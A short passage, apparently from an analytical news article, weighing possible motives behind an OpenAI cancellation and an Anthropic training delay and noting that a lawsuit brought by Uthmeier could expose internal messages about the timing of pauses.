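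These explanations fit the cancellation about as well as OpenAI's own account does, and all of them could be true. They fit Anthropic's training delay less well, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't injure anyone or lead to a lawsuit. Uthmeier's case may help show which motives drove OpenAI's decisions. If it reaches discovery, the messages in which managers chose the dates of the pauses could become public, as messages about the 2023 crisis did in Musk's lawsuit.
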